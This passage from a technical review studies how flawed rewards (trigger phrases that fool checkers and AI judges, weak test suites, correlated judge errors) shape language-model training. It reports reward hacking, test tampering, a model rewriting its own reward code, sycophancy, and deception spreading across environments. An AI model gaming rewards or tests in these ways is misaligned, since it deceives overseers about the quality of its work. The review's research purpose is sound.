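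Gupta and Joshi summarise this by saying that the loss of accuracy follows the conditional advantage multiplied by the initial frequency. Egashira and colleagues name these two factors but do not multiply them, and the four examples don't fit a product. The products for "let me verify" and "reason step by" are both slightly negative, at −0.8% and −1.7%, yet one policy was almost unharmed and the other was useless. It works better to consider separately whether the trigger is common enough to spread and what kind of behaviour comes with it.

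Frequency probably matters so much because it affects whether the faulty reward reinforces the trigger before correct rewards train the policy out of using it. The policies wrote four responses per sum, so a trigger with a frequency of 5.9% is absent from about 78% of these groups of four, and in those groups the checker rewards only right answers. If the trigger tends to accompany wrong answers, training on those groups makes the policy use it less. At 12.8%, only about 58% of groups lack the trigger, so the faulty reward has more chances to reinforce it. Even the rarer phrases appeared in one response in twenty, so these runs did not test triggers that the starting model almost never produces.

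### A trigger that works in only some tasks

In most of these experiments, the trigger worked on every sum. In a varied training run, a faulty checker might cover only some of the tasks. Egashira and colleagues did not test this case, so the following is an inference from their results.

Let f be the share of tasks in which the trigger works, and suppose the policy can't detect which tasks those are. A response like the fake program, which is almost never right, gets an average reward of f, while an ordinary response gets an average reward equal to the policy's current accuracy. The fake program therefore gets more reward only while f is higher than that accuracy. If the trigger works in 10% of tasks and the policy starts at 20% accuracy, the fake program gets less reward from the beginning. If the trigger works in 50% of tasks, the fake program gets more reward at first but less once ordinary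 accuracy passes 50%, provided the policy hasn't already stopped producing ordinary responses.

Two other experiments fit this calculation. In one, the checker rewarded "python" only some of the time. At a probability of 80%, Qwen3-1.7B's accuracy fell and then partly recovered. At 50%, the models did not exploit the word and learned almost normally. In the other, the researchers switched between the faulty checker and an accurate one. Using the accurate checker at one step in ten did not prevent the "python" collapse, but using it at every second step did.

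The calculation is different for a trigger that does not interfere with the task. Adding "Certainly" to an ordinary response leaves the reward unchanged where the checker works and raises it where the checker is faulty. At 20% accuracy and with f at 10%, adding the word raises the average reward from 0.2 to 0.28. The word should therefore spread to every task, even if it works in only a few. Accuracy would still improve, because the checker is correct in the other 90% of tasks.

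Something similar happened when the two checkers alternated. Using the accurate checker at one step in ten was enough to turn the plateaus into delays, but in most cases the policy kept the trigger and combined it with correct reasoning. Varied tasks may therefore protect a skill without removing a habit that the faulty tasks taught. A policy loses no reward on the accurately checked tasks by keeping such a habit, so those tasks are not distinguishing situations for it.

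This changes if the policy can recognise the faulty tasks, because it can then write fake programs on those tasks, where they earn reward, and do the sums on the rest, however small f is. Neither experiment could reveal such behaviour, because nothing in a sum indicated whether "python" would work that time. Real tasks often contain such clues, and their errors may also be persistent, like those in the test suites that Zhang studied.

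### A judge that accepted an empty opening

A policy can find a trigger phrase that nobody planted. Where fixed rules can't compare answers, developers often use a language model as a *judge* to check whether a response agrees with the right answer. Gupta and Joshi report that judges accepted responses that contained no answer, only a single symbol such as a colon or a stock phrase that might open a piece of reasoning. Llama-3-70B accepted such responses about 81% of the time on average, Qwen2.5-72B about 67% and GPT-4o about 15%, but larger judges did not reliably accept fewer of them.

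When researchers trained a policy with a judge that had this weakness, 94% of the policy's outputs became the words "Thought Process:". Like "Certainly", the phrase might begin a good response, but this judge also accepted it alone. The policy could therefore drop the mathematics that would normally follow, and training collapsed. The error was triggerable and shared across questions, so a greater variety of questions would not have helped, because one judge marked all the answers and the phrase worked whatever the question was.

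The researchers who found this weakness also trained a judge on cut-off responses marked as wrong, and such phrases then fooled it only about 0.1% of the time. They did not test whether a policy trained against the improved judge would find some other phrase that worked. In a separate study that Gupta and Joshi cover, training a judge to reject known triggers prevented the earlier collapses, but a new search found other triggers that worked between 9% and 31% of the time.

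Not every judge leads to collapse. In *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, a policy trained with a 30-billion-parameter judge scored 0.871, close to the 0.900 reached with accurate rewards, while training with a 4-billion-parameter judge led to a score of only 0.704. These were single runs, and chance can decide whether a policy finds a weakness in its judge. Gupta and Joshi describe ten training runs on mathematics problems, identical except for the random seed. Five collapsed, mostly because the policy learned within about 170 steps to exploit the judge's acceptance of empty responses.

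## Faulty test suites whose errors differ from task to task

The checkers that accepted "python" or an empty opening had the same flaw on every question. Programming tasks usually come with their own tests, so the flaws can differ. For example, one task's tests may miss a sorting bug, while another's may miss a bug in handling dates. These errors seem more likely to average out across tasks, because a wrong program that passes one task's tests won't pass the next task's.

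Weak tests were already a known problem in this field by 2022, when *Competition-Level Code Generation with AlphaCode* reported that generating extra tests and dropping poorly tested problems had cut its dataset's estimated false-positive rate from 62% to 4%.

### Why a weak test repeats its mistake

A test runs a program on a fixed input and compares the output with a stored answer. Suppose a task asks for the largest number in a list, and all three of its tests use positive numbers. A program that starts its running maximum at zero passes all three, although it wrongly returns 0 for a list of negative numbers. It will pass on every attempt because the inputs and stored answers stay the same.

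Random errors would average out over repeated attempts. But with the three fixed tests, the faulty program and a correct one both get a reward of 1 every time, so training doesn't favour the correct one.

### One set of tasks, two sets of tests

Zhang measured how such errors affect training. The experiment used MBPP, a public collection of short Python tasks with about three tests each, and MBPP+, which adds about 105 tests per task. Zhang trained Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B-Instruct, an open model with 1.5 billion parameters, on 250 of these tasks for 400 steps. The reward came from the original tests in five runs and from the added tests in five others. Both groups of runs used the same five random seeds and the same settings.

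Zhang then tested all the models on 292 tasks they had not trained on, 128 from MBPP and 164 from a similar collection, HumanEval+. Zhang graded both groups' programs with the extra tests, so a model that had learned to write programs with hidden bugs would lose points.

Zhang preregistered the experiment by fixing the main questions and methods before collecting the data. The answers to those questions are *confirmatory*. Other findings are *exploratory*, meaning that Zhang chose the analysis after seeing data, so these findings are more likely to reflect chance or a lucky choice of method.

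### Higher reward, similar skill

The models trained with the original tests earned 8.37 percentage points more reward during training. Of all the programs those models wrote, 8.82% passed the original tests but failed the extra ones, and these false positives are enough to account for the whole difference in reward.

In the main confirmatory result, the models trained with the extra tests were ahead by only 0.20 points on the held-out tasks. Zhang had decided in advance to accept a gap below 1.5 points, and the upper confidence bound on the gap was 0.75. Six ways of calculating that bound all gave values between 0.70 and 1.07.

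The result is less reassuring because the gains from training were small. Both groups improved by only 2.3 to 2.9 points on the held-out MBPP tasks and by 1.6 to 1.7 on HumanEval+, so a loss of 0.75 points would be about a third of the average gain. The faulty rewards could have cancelled a noticeable part of the benefit of training, though the experiment rules out that they cancelled most of it.

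### Where the false rewards fell

Before training, Zhang had the untrained model write 16 programs for each task and counted how many of those that passed the original tests failed the extra ones. This audit took little compute and predicted which tasks would have more false rewards. The rank correlation between a task's audit score and its share of false positives in training was 0.80, or 0.79 after adjusting for task difficulty. On the 77 training tasks that the audit marked as leaky, 45.9% of rewarded programs were false positives, compared with 2.1% on the other 173. Both findings are confirmatory.

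The errors were also concentrated, and repairing the tests of 18 tasks would have removed about half of the false positives. However, a sample of 16 programs can miss a rare bug, and during training, false positives appeared on 74 tasks that had looked clean.

A correct program can fail an extra test. In one MBPP task, the program must find the length of the longest run of capital letters, but the expected answers in the extra tests came from a faulty reference program. For the input "Aaa", the expected answer is 0, although the correct answer is 1. Of that task's 102 extra tests, 48 have wrong expected answers. Some other tasks have extra tests with inputs that the task description rules out.

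Zhang had planned to check only samples of the false positives by hand, but two samples contained too many such disputed cases, so Zhang classified all 2,821 false positives under written rules. By this exploratory count, 1,342 programs, or 47.57%, contained a real bug. The 95% interval runs from 36.4% to 60.5%. The percentage gives every rewarded program equal weight, so a few tasks with many false positives strongly affect it. Under an earlier set of rules, the figure was 68.84%. It fell as Zhang found more defects in the extra tests, and finding others might lower it further.

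### Whether training reinforced the bugs

In 11.9% of the groups with at least one program that passed the original tests, every passing program was a false positive, so training could reinforce only wrong programs. Even so, the share of false positives among rewarded programs rose only from 14.5% in the first quarter of training to 15.2% in the last, a change well within chance.

Zhang's exploratory explanation is that the weak tests selected mistakes the model already made. To check this, Zhang looked at 11 tasks where false positives kept producing a characteristic wrong output, and sampled new programs from untrained models. On 9 of the 11 tasks, that output was at least as common among the samples that passed the original tests but failed the extra ones as it was after training. Two other ways of counting gave 7 and 10 tasks. The models also had not settled on a single program that earned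 reward. On the task where false positives persisted most, all 55 programs with a verified bug were different. A search for deliberate cheating, such as programs that recognise the tests, found none.

The bugs might have spread in a longer run, so Zhang preregistered 12 new runs of 800 steps with two other models, DeepSeek-Coder and Llama-3.2-1B. The share of groups in which only false positives passed did not grow in either model. The evidence for this is fairly strong for DeepSeek-Coder but weaker for Llama-3.2-1B, where the test had a 63% chance of missing a rise of about four points.

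Even these runs gave the models few chances to learn a bug that earns reward on only one task. Zhang's counts imply that a 400-step run produced about 6,400 programs, or about 26 per task, which is roughly three groups of eight. An 800-step run doubles that.

### The two replications

Zhang repeated the 400-step experiment with DeepSeek-Coder (1.3 billion parameters) and Llama-3.2-1B. The DeepSeek run was to be the decisive test, and it met all three criteria Zhang had set for it in advance: the audit predicted the false rewards, leaky tasks had a larger share of false positives than the others, and at least 10% of false positives contained real bugs.

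| Finding | Status | Qwen | DeepSeek | Llama |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rank correlation between audit and false rewards | Confirmatory | 0.80 | 0.81 | 0.70 |
| Extra share of false positives on leaky tasks | Confirmatory | 43.8 points | 45.6 points | 34.4 points |
| False positives with a verified bug | Exploratory | 47.6% | 45.4% | 62.8% |
| Lead of extra-test models on leaky held-out tasks | Exploratory | 1.6 points | −1.4 points | Positive but uncertain |

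The upper bound on the average held-out gap was below 1.5 points for both models, although Llama's exceeded 1.5 points on the MBPP tasks alone. Llama's higher share of verified bugs is the least reliable of the three results, because Zhang audited its programs less thoroughly and 9.3% of the failures were not valid Python.

The last row covers held-out tasks of the kind that the original tests check badly. Its results don't establish whether the false rewards taught the models something harmful. The Qwen models trained with the original tests did slightly worse on these tasks, but five tasks accounted for 60% of the gap, and the DeepSeek models showed the opposite pattern.

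### Did the errors average out?

The particular bugs did not spread between tasks. A program that miscounts capital letters earns nothing on a task about sums of squares, so rewarding it on the capital-letters task cannot directly teach the policy to write it for other tasks. A more general habit, such as ignoring unusual inputs, could have spread, because the tests for many tasks leave those inputs out. This habit would be the shared part of the error in the variance formula. The many extra tests on the held-out tasks should have exposed it. The small gap therefore suggests that the shared part was weak, or that the models had too little training to pick it up.

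This is not evidence that rewards on some tasks cancelled errors learned on others, because the Qwen models apparently learned few errors to cancel. False positives did not become more common even on the training tasks. A policy that recognises each task could learn a different bug for each one with a leaky test suite, whatever it earned on the others. The Qwen models didn't, perhaps because they made few attempts at each task, or because correct programs, where they wrote any, earned just as much as faulty ones.

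The original tests were also fairly accurate overall, accepting only about 18% of the programs that failed at least one of the two sets of tests. If they rejected few correct programs, the J from the previous section was around 0.8, so we would expect the models to learn. But the tests were much less accurate on some tasks than this average suggests. On tasks where every passing program in the audit had been a false positive, 94.6% of the rewarded programs in groups with mixed rewards were false positives too.

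Testing averaging directly would require varying the number of tasks and the correlation between their errors, and Zhang varied neither. Researchers could keep the total number of attempts fixed and train on 25, 250 or 2,500 tasks with unrelated gaps in their tests. They could then repeat the runs with tests that all omit the same kind of input, such as empty lists. If a general habit is what spreads, adding tasks should help in the first set of runs and do little in the second.

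Zhang limits the conclusions to models of 1 to 1.5 billion parameters, short training and short tasks. The models also made honest-looking mistakes, so we can't infer from the results what a model would do if it could work out how to deceive the tests.

### Longer tasks and larger models

The evidence is mixed for repairing bugs in real software projects, which takes much longer than an MBPP task. In *What Makes Good Data for Training Coding Agents?*, a separate group, Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026), trained a 9-billion-parameter model on such repairs. They examined 1,854 different repairs that had passed the tests and found that at least 26.1% were wrong because they broke something that had worked before. They then wrote new tests for 143 of their 512 training tasks.

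The model's reward on those 143 tasks fell by about 13 points, but its behaviour hardly changed. When the researchers applied the new tests to repairs by models trained without them, the reward fell by almost as much. In those earlier runs, the new tests rejected about 19% of passing repairs throughout training, so false positives became neither more nor less common, as in the MBPP experiment. Scores on held-out tasks did not change detectably, but this is weaker evidence than the MBPP result because the held-out tests also accept some wrong repairs.

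False negatives seem to have done more damage. Of the tasks whose tests the group judged, 55% had a test that rejected correct repairs. One task required a warning message without specifying its wording, but the hidden test accepted only the original developers' exact sentence. In one set of eight attempts, every program added a warning, but only the two that reproduced the sentence received a reward. Models trained on audited tasks scored 2.4 and 2.7 points higher on two benchmarks than models trained on the same number of original tasks of similar difficulty. The audit removed faulty tests but also changed which tasks were in the pool, so we can't attribute the whole gain to better rewards.

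Each of these tests demanded a different unstated detail, so the errors had little in common, but this variety didn't make them harmless. Even if such errors cancel out, training the model to produce an arbitrary sentence uses up attempts that could have taught it to repair software.

False positives can also harm training. *AceReason-Nemotron* (2025) reports that mixing problems with weak tests into the training set made a model settle early on a worse policy or collapse. In *Arctic-SWE*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained a model with 4 billion parameters on 4,889 repair tasks, once with the original tests and once with strengthened ones. The model trained with the strengthened tests solved 59.1% of held-out tasks after 200 steps, while the one trained with the original tests never exceeded 55.5% in 350 steps. Most of the paper's comparisons rest on single runs, so chance may account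 for part of this difference.

One reason for the contrast with MBPP may be that all 4,889 tasks had tests known to accept a wrong repair, whereas the audit marked only 31% of Zhang's training tasks as leaky. The wrong repairs may also have had more in common. One task was to rename the class EnumMeta to EnumType, and a single line that made the new name refer to the old class earned full reward without renaming anything. On other tasks, a repair could pass by handling only the case in the bug report. The exact code differs each time, but doing just enough to remove the reported symptom could work on many of the tasks, which would make it a shared error.

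Liu and colleagues did not test for such a habit, and their training method suggests another explanation. The method drops a task once all eight attempts in a group pass. By step 250, it had dropped 40.9% of the tasks with the original tests and 29.0% with the strengthened ones. False positives may therefore have caused it to drop tasks that the model had not solved.

Strengthening a test suite can make it reject correct programs. In one example from *Reinforcement Learning for Code Optimization* (2026), additional tests reduced a problem's false-positive rate from 20.28% to 3.00%, but also reduced the share of correct solutions that passed from 100% to 80.52%. The paper's filtering rules therefore limit how many correct solutions the new tests may reject.

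## Several graders instead of one

A flaw in a single grader affects every task it marks, so varying the tasks would not remove the error. Using several graders could cancel it, because the others may not share the flaw. How much of the error they cancel depends on how often the graders make the same mistakes.

### Combining the scores

Developers usually train a *reward model*, the network that predicts human ratings, on comparisons in which someone has chosen the better of two responses. It gives each response a score. If r(A) and r(B) are the scores of two responses, the usual formula is

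P(a person prefers A to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(r(B) − r(A)))

so a lead of 1 point means a 73% chance of being preferred. Researchers speak of *overoptimisation* when a policy trains on these scores and they keep rising while the real quality of its responses falls.

An *ensemble* is a group of reward models that score the same response. In *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023) compared three ways of combining the scores: the mean, the minimum, and the mean minus a penalty for disagreement. The penalty is the variance of the scores multiplied by a constant. In the following invented example, the constant is 0.5 and three reward models score three answers to a question. The accurate answer is the one people would want on reflection.

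| Answer | Model 1 | Model 2 | Model 3 | Mean | Minimum | Mean with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate | 1.0 | 1.1 | 1.2 | 1.1 | 1.0 | 1.1 |
| Off-topic | 6.0 | −1.0 | −1.0 | 1.3 | −1.0 | −4.1 |
| Padded | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2.2 | 2.0 | 1.8 | 2.0 |

Model 1 overrates the off-topic answer so badly that the answer's mean score exceeds that of the accurate answer. Taking the minimum or applying the penalty prevents this. But all three models overrate the padded answer, so it scores highest under every rule. The penalty hardly affects it because the models agree.

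Taking the minimum makes sense only if the reward models' scores are comparable. The formula uses only the difference between two scores, so a reward model could add 10 points to every response to a question and still predict the same choices. It would then almost never supply the minimum. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, prevented this by training their reward models to give the two responses in each comparison scores that sum to roughly zero.

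Strict rules also reject more right responses. Suppose three checkers each accept 10% of wrong responses and reject 10% of right ones, independently of each other. If all three must accept a response, only 0.1% of wrong responses pass, but only 73% of right ones do. The gap J between the average rewards of right and wrong responses falls from 0.8 with one checker to 0.73, whereas a majority vote would raise it to 0.94. Requiring unanimity is therefore a poor defence against random errors, but it helps against triggerable ones, because a trigger then has to work on all three checkers.

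### What ensembles of reward models achieved

Coste and colleagues tested ensembles in a simulation. A reward model with 7 billion parameters replaced human raters, and its scores defined true quality. The researchers trained much smaller reward models on its choices, and in some runs reversed a quarter of the choices at random to imitate disagreement between people. The five members of each ensemble started from the same pretrained network and trained on the same data. They differed only in the random seed, which set the starting values of the scoring layer and the order of the data.

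In one test, the policy wrote up to 12,500 responses to a prompt and the ensemble picked the best. With a quarter of the choices reversed, picking by the mean eventually led to overoptimisation, but picking by the minimum or the penalised mean did not. All three rules improved final quality by up to about 75% over a single reward model. In reinforcement learning, the two stricter rules reduced overoptimisation, and adding a small penalty for drifting from the starting model eliminated it. Eliminating it with a single reward model took a drift penalty 20 times as large, which lowered the final quality.

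The simulation suited ensembles well. The large model's choices were right by definition, so no bias in them could count as an error, and the researchers added only random errors.

Eisenstein and colleagues used real human comparisons for two of their three tasks and reached a less favourable conclusion. They pretrained a language model five times at each of three sizes, from 220 million to 3 billion parameters, changing only the random seed. They then fine-tuned each copy as a reward model five times, giving 25 reward models per task and size. This let them compare ensembles whose five members differed in pretraining with ensembles whose members differed only in fine-tuning.

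On ordinary comparisons, the 25 models were about equally accurate. But when two models with different pretraining each picked the best of 16 responses, they picked different ones more than half the time. Ensembles benefit from this disagreement. For summaries of Reddit posts, the responses picked by a single 3-billion-parameter reward model beat those of the starting policy 85.3% of the time. The figure was 87.3% for ensembles whose members differed in fine-tuning and 90% for those whose members differed in pretraining. A larger reward model trained on the same comparisons decided the winners, so it may have shared some of the smaller models' errors.

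During reinforcement learning, the larger reward model's scores sometimes fell while the training reward kept rising. This happened most with single reward models and least with ensembles whose members differed in pretraining. A separate language model, which had not been trained on the comparisons, detected more reward hacking than the larger reward model did.

Some habits grew even when the members of the ensemble differed in pretraining:

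- Policies trained to be helpful began to write lists. About 8% of responses in the human comparisons were in list form, but after training roughly half were.
- Policies trained to summarise doubled the length of their summaries, and the longest passage they copied from the original also doubled.
- Policies trained for factual consistency wrote shorter summaries with fewer numbers, which leaves less to get wrong.

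These habits probably have different origins. In the human comparisons, the preferred summaries were slightly longer and copied slightly more, so training may have exaggerated a real preference of the raters. Lists were about equally common among preferred and rejected responses, so the raters' choices don't obviously explain the habit of writing lists. Eisenstein and colleagues suggest that a policy can move so far from the training data that all the reward models extrapolate in the same wrong way. An ensemble can't detect this error through disagreement, because its members agree.

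Later work reduced the computation that ensembles need. *Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* (2024) reports that three scoring layers on one shared network did about as well as three separate reward models. But layers on a shared network have the same pretraining, and differences in pretraining helped most in Eisenstein and colleagues' experiments.

### How often AI judges make the same mistakes

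Judges from different companies differ in far more than a random seed, so we might expect their errors to be less alike. Kohli (2026) tested this in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, the source of Gupta and Joshi's figure of two effective votes. The study gave nine models from seven families 1,000 items from each of several datasets. In the main dataset, a judge decides whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, and the majority of 100 human answers counts as right.

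Kohli recorded which judges were wrong on each item, calculated the correlation between the errors of every pair of judges, and put the average into the effective-number formula. The average correlation was 0.39 on the main dataset, which makes the nine judges equivalent to 2.18 independent votes. On RewardBench, a collection of response pairs in which one is known to be better, the correlation was 0.44 and the panel was equivalent to 1.99 votes.

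On the main dataset, the panel's majority vote was right 72.0% of the time, almost the same as the best single judge at 71.8%. If the judges had made errors independently at the same rates, the majority would have been right about 94% of the time. All nine judges were wrong on 51 items, compared with fewer than one expected under independence. Using judges from different companies helped little, and the most correlated pair, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, came from different companies and had a correlation of 0.60. Asking the judges to reason step by step raised the average correlation to 0.46.

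More accurate judges may share even more of their errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that when two models are both wrong, they give the same wrong answer more often if both are accurate overall. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026), three newer models, GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, were each right on 91% to 93% of 400 pairs from RewardBench. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.56, so the three judges were worth 1.4 independent votes. A panel of ten judges, made from five small open models with two prompts each, had an error correlation of about 0.2 and was worth roughly 3.5 independent votes on a larger set of pairs.

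When Hossain and colleagues added five small open judges to six leading ones, the effective number of independent votes rose from 1.9 to 3.8, because the two groups' errors had a correlation of only 0.07. But the mixed panel's majority was right on 91.5% of pairs, compared with 93.3% for the three leading judges from different companies. The small models were wrong about a third of the time, so much of what they added was independent error.

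Wrong answer keys can exaggerate these correlations, because judges that answer correctly then appear to make the same mistake. *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) examined 160 test questions on which all 37 models were marked wrong, and found that some of the agreement came from flaws in the test. The effect is larger for accurate judges. Suppose 3% of the labels are wrong, and two judges each make independent mistakes on 5% of the other pairs. Both would appear to be wrong about 8% of the time, and their apparent errors would have a correlation of 0.36. If one of them were paired with a judge that is really wrong a third of the time, the correlation would be 0.07, the same as Hossain and colleagues measured between leading and small models.

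That match doesn't prove that wrong labels caused Hossain and colleagues' result, but there is some reason to suspect it. They used the second version of RewardBench, which Kohli avoided because AI models had supplied some of its labels. They found that randomly reversing up to 10% of labels barely changed the correlation among the ten open judges, but those judges made so many mistakes of their own that a few bad labels would matter little. The real correlation between the best judges could still be well below 0.56.

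A low correlation also does not prove that a panel is safe, because an average over all pairs of judges can hide a group that fails together. Hossain and colleagues simulated a shared weakness by changing which responses counted as right, so that judges strongly influenced by the order of the two responses tended to be wrong together. When they did this to 20% of response pairs, the correlation between the votes fell from 0.22 to 0.07 and the apparent effective number rose from 3.4 to 6.0, but decisions supported by at least three-quarters of the panel became less reliable.

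### Training against a panel

All these measurements use fixed sets of responses. Training can push the policy toward responses that the whole panel overrates, so even a rare shared error may become common. Gupta and Joshi found no reinforcement-learning test of methods that account for correlation between judges, but at least one training run has used a simpler panel.

Rentschler and Roberts (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation*, trained Qwen3-4B-Base, an open model with 4 billion parameters, on school mathematics problems. A judge read each solution without seeing the correct answer, and the reward was the logarithm of the probability it gave to "Yes" when asked whether the solution's answer was correct. At first, the policy was its own judge. Its accuracy rose from about 30% to over 90%, almost as fast as with a checker that had the correct answers. In much longer runs,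 accuracy collapsed while the reward kept rising. The policy had learned to repeat its answer and add empty statements that it was the only logical conclusion.

The researchers then added three judges from other model families (Llama, SmolLM and Mistral) and averaged the four logarithms. The reward became smoother, but accuracy still collapsed late in training. The policy found stock phrases that most of the judges accepted.

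This average was stricter than an ordinary average of the probabilities, because one low-scoring judge could lower the reward much more. If three judges give "Yes" a probability of 99% and the fourth gives 1%, the panel's reward is the same as that of a single judge giving 31%, whereas the ordinary average would be about 75%. Using the lowest judge's score as the reward would have been stricter still and might have delayed or prevented the collapse, but Rentschler and Roberts did not try it. All four judges were also fairly small, and one was the policy itself, which changed during training.

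Rentschler and Roberts got much better results by going back to a single judge and showing it the right answer for a small share of the problems. With 10% of the answers known, accuracy stayed stable, and with 1% it declined only slightly. The policy couldn't see which problems these were, so they served as distinguishing situations, in which a stock phrase with a wrong answer earned less than a right answer. They may also have had more influence than their number suggests, because once nearly every response to the other problems earns close to the maximum reward, the advantages on those problems are near zero, and the few problems with known answers provide most of the remaining training signal.

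Other results suggest that an exploit can carry over from one judge to another. The openers that fooled single judges worked on models from several families, so a panel of those models would have shared the flaw. In another study that Gupta and Joshi cover, researchers trained policies against judges that reason before deciding, and used another judge's verdicts as the measure of true quality. The policies' outputs fooled that judge too.

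### What more human raters can remove

Human raters disagree often enough for averaging to be useful. Coste and colleagues cite agreement rates between them of 60% to 75%. Additional raters will usually outvote one rater's mistakes and quirks, such as a careless click, a misread question or a dislike of exclamation marks.

Kohli estimated that ten human labels carried as much information as 4.0 to 5.8 independent ones, depending on the dataset. By the effective-number formula, that implies a correlation between people's errors of about 0.08 to 0.17, well below that of the AI judges. But this comparison favours people, because the majority of 100 people defined the right answer, so a bias that most people share would count as correct. The estimate therefore describes how quickly a group of raters approaches the majority opinion.

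In the earlier example, raters were right 75% of the time on nine-tenths of the questions and 25% of the time on the rest. Suppose a developer collects several independent ratings for each question and uses the majority rating.

| Raters per question | Right on most questions | Right on the other tenth | Right overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 75% | 25% | 70% |
| 5 | 90% | 10% | 82% |
| 25 | 99.7% | 0.3% | 90% |

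Overall label accuracy rises from 70% to 90%, so the developer has good reason to think the extra raters were worth paying for. But on the remaining tenth of examples, almost all the labels are now wrong.

Most raters may share some biases, such as the slight preferences for longer summaries and more copying in Eisenstein and colleagues' data, though a longer summary is sometimes better. They may also share false beliefs. Adding raters from the same population would reproduce a shared bias, while raters with relevant expertise or more time to check might correct it.

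Rentschler and Roberts mention sycophancy, which means telling people what they want to hear. It is unusual because raters with opposite opinions reward opposite answers. If users state their opinions and then rate the responses, the policy can earn reward by agreeing with each user. Errors in favour of particular opinions might cancel across users, but every user rewards the habit of agreeing. Having several people with different opinions rate the same response should help, because only some of them will like hearing the user's view repeated.

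When developers use AI judges to find human mistakes, both the judge and the human could be wrong. *SEAL* (Revel, Cargnelutti and colleagues, 2025) studied a reward model trained on a public set of 160,800 human comparisons. Even after training, the model gave a higher score to the response the human had rejected in 26% of pairs. *SEAL* also used GPT-4 Turbo to label the responses for helpfulness and harmlessness. These labels matched the human choice in 86% of the pairs where the reward model had agreed with the human both before and after training, but in only 34% of the pairs where it had disagreed both times.

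Revel and colleagues attribute part of the disagreement to ambiguous or noisy comparisons, where the two models may have been right to differ from the human label. The models may also share a preference that people don't have. Asking twenty more people about a disputed pair would help to separate these explanations. If most agreed with the models, the first rater probably made a mistake. If most agreed with the first rater, the models probably share an error, although the people could share one instead.

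## When exploits learned in one environment spread to others

AI judges make the same mistakes partly because they resemble each other. But even when the reward errors in a training run have unrelated causes, the policy can learn one habit that exploits them all. Writing each environment's reward separately would not prevent this.

### How unrelated flaws can teach one habit

Suppose a policy trains on programming tasks in three environments. In the first, it can change the tests that grade its program. In the second, it can read the expected answers. The third gives credit to any program that reports success. Each exploit works in only one environment, so the errors are idiosyncratic and the correlation r between them is close to 0. But the policy might learn to start every task by looking for a way to get the reward without doing the work. All three environments reward that habit, so for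 the choice between looking for flaws and working honestly, r is close to 1.

The correlation therefore depends on both the rewards and the behaviours we compare. Each additional flawed environment adds an unrelated error if the policy learns separate exploits, but gives the policy more practice at finding flaws if it learns to look for them.

Sound environments, where the reward is right, might still outweigh the flawed ones. Let f be the share of environments that are flawed, and g the average reward that the habit adds in them. Let c be the average reward that it costs in a sound environment, where time spent looking for flaws is time lost to the task. Over the whole training run, the habit changes the average reward by

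f·g − (1 − f)·c

This is positive if f is greater than c/(g + c). With g = 0.5 and c = 0.1, the habit increases reward overall once more than about 17% of environments are flawed. If the policy looks around briefly and then does the task properly, c might be only 0.01, and the threshold falls to about 2%. The number of environments does not appear in the formula, so 10,000 environments protect no better than 100 if the same share is flawed. Sound environments help only if the habit loses reward in them, which makes them distinguishing situations for that habit.

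The habit of looking for exploits could also undo the protection that comes from making few attempts in each environment. If a policy has a 1 in 1,000 chance of finding a given exploit on each attempt, it has a 2.6% chance of finding it in 26 attempts at the task, about as many as in Zhang's 400-step runs. If the habit raises the chance per attempt to 1 in 20, the chance over 26 attempts rises to 74%.

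These figures are invented, and a language model might not form such a habit. It could instead learn separate tricks, or a habit that applies only to tasks much like its training tasks.

### From flattery to tampering

In 2024, Carson Denison and colleagues at Anthropic ran an early test, described in *Sycophancy to Subterfuge*. They trained a language model on a series of environments that it could game in increasingly serious ways, beginning with flattering a user's political views. Training on the early environments led to more gaming in the later ones. After the whole series, the model rewrote the code that calculated its own reward in 45 of 32,768 attempts, although no training environment had rewarded that. Retraining the model not to game the early environments reduced the tampering but did not eliminate it, and adding harmlessness training did not prevent it.

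The flaws in that series differed from each other, so it tests for a general habit better than repeated training on one flaw does. But the researchers arranged the environments so that each step led towards the next. A developer's environments aren't ordered this way, and the exploits in them may differ much more from each other.

*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024) reported a similar spread among models trained on user ratings. The models gamed the feedback in held-out versions of their training environments, and in some cases in entirely different environments. For example, a model that learned to game feedback while giving advice also lied consistently when acting as a booking assistant. Standard benchmarks barely detected the change. The reward had much the same flaw in every environment, because pleased users give good ratings whether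 or not the model has served them well. The result is therefore evidence that one exploit can spread to new settings, but weaker evidence that a policy that has learned one exploit will look for others.

### From a number puzzle to programming

In *Countdown-Code*, Khalifa, Khan and colleagues (2026) tested transfer in a setting where they could measure reward hacking exactly. In the game Countdown, a player combines a set of numbers to reach a target. The model received the puzzle in one file and the test for its solution in another, and it could change both. It could earn the reward by solving the puzzle, or by cheating by weakening the test or changing the puzzle. A separate check, not used in training, showed whether the model had solved the original puzzle.

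All 4,000 training puzzles had this flaw, but six of the eight models that went straight into reinforcement learning got better at the puzzle without learning to exploit it. The researchers also had models imitate about 15,600 worked solutions by o4-mini, an OpenAI model, before reinforcement learning. All of these solutions passed the test, but about 1.2% did so by cheating. After this step, several models that had not learned to cheat before did learn to during reinforcement learning, though Llama-3.1-8B still did not. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct cheated on 96% of puzzles in its final evaluation.

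When the researchers removed the cheating examples before the imitation stage, the same Qwen model's cheating rate stayed near zero, even though every puzzle in the later training still had the flaw. So a flaw in every environment can do little harm if the starting policy almost never exploits it, as the theory of policy-gradient methods predicts. Whether a cheating habit forms depends only partly on the share of environments that are flawed.

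Khalifa and colleagues gave small models 2,000 examples each, of which 5%, 10% or 20% showed cheating. Larger shares led to earlier hacking. Llama-3.2-3B ended at a hacking rate of roughly 80% whatever the share, while Qwen2.5-3B levelled off at about 19% with the smallest share and around half with the larger ones. The environments were flawed throughout, so the experiment does not show what would have happened if half of the puzzles had used a test the models could not tamper with.

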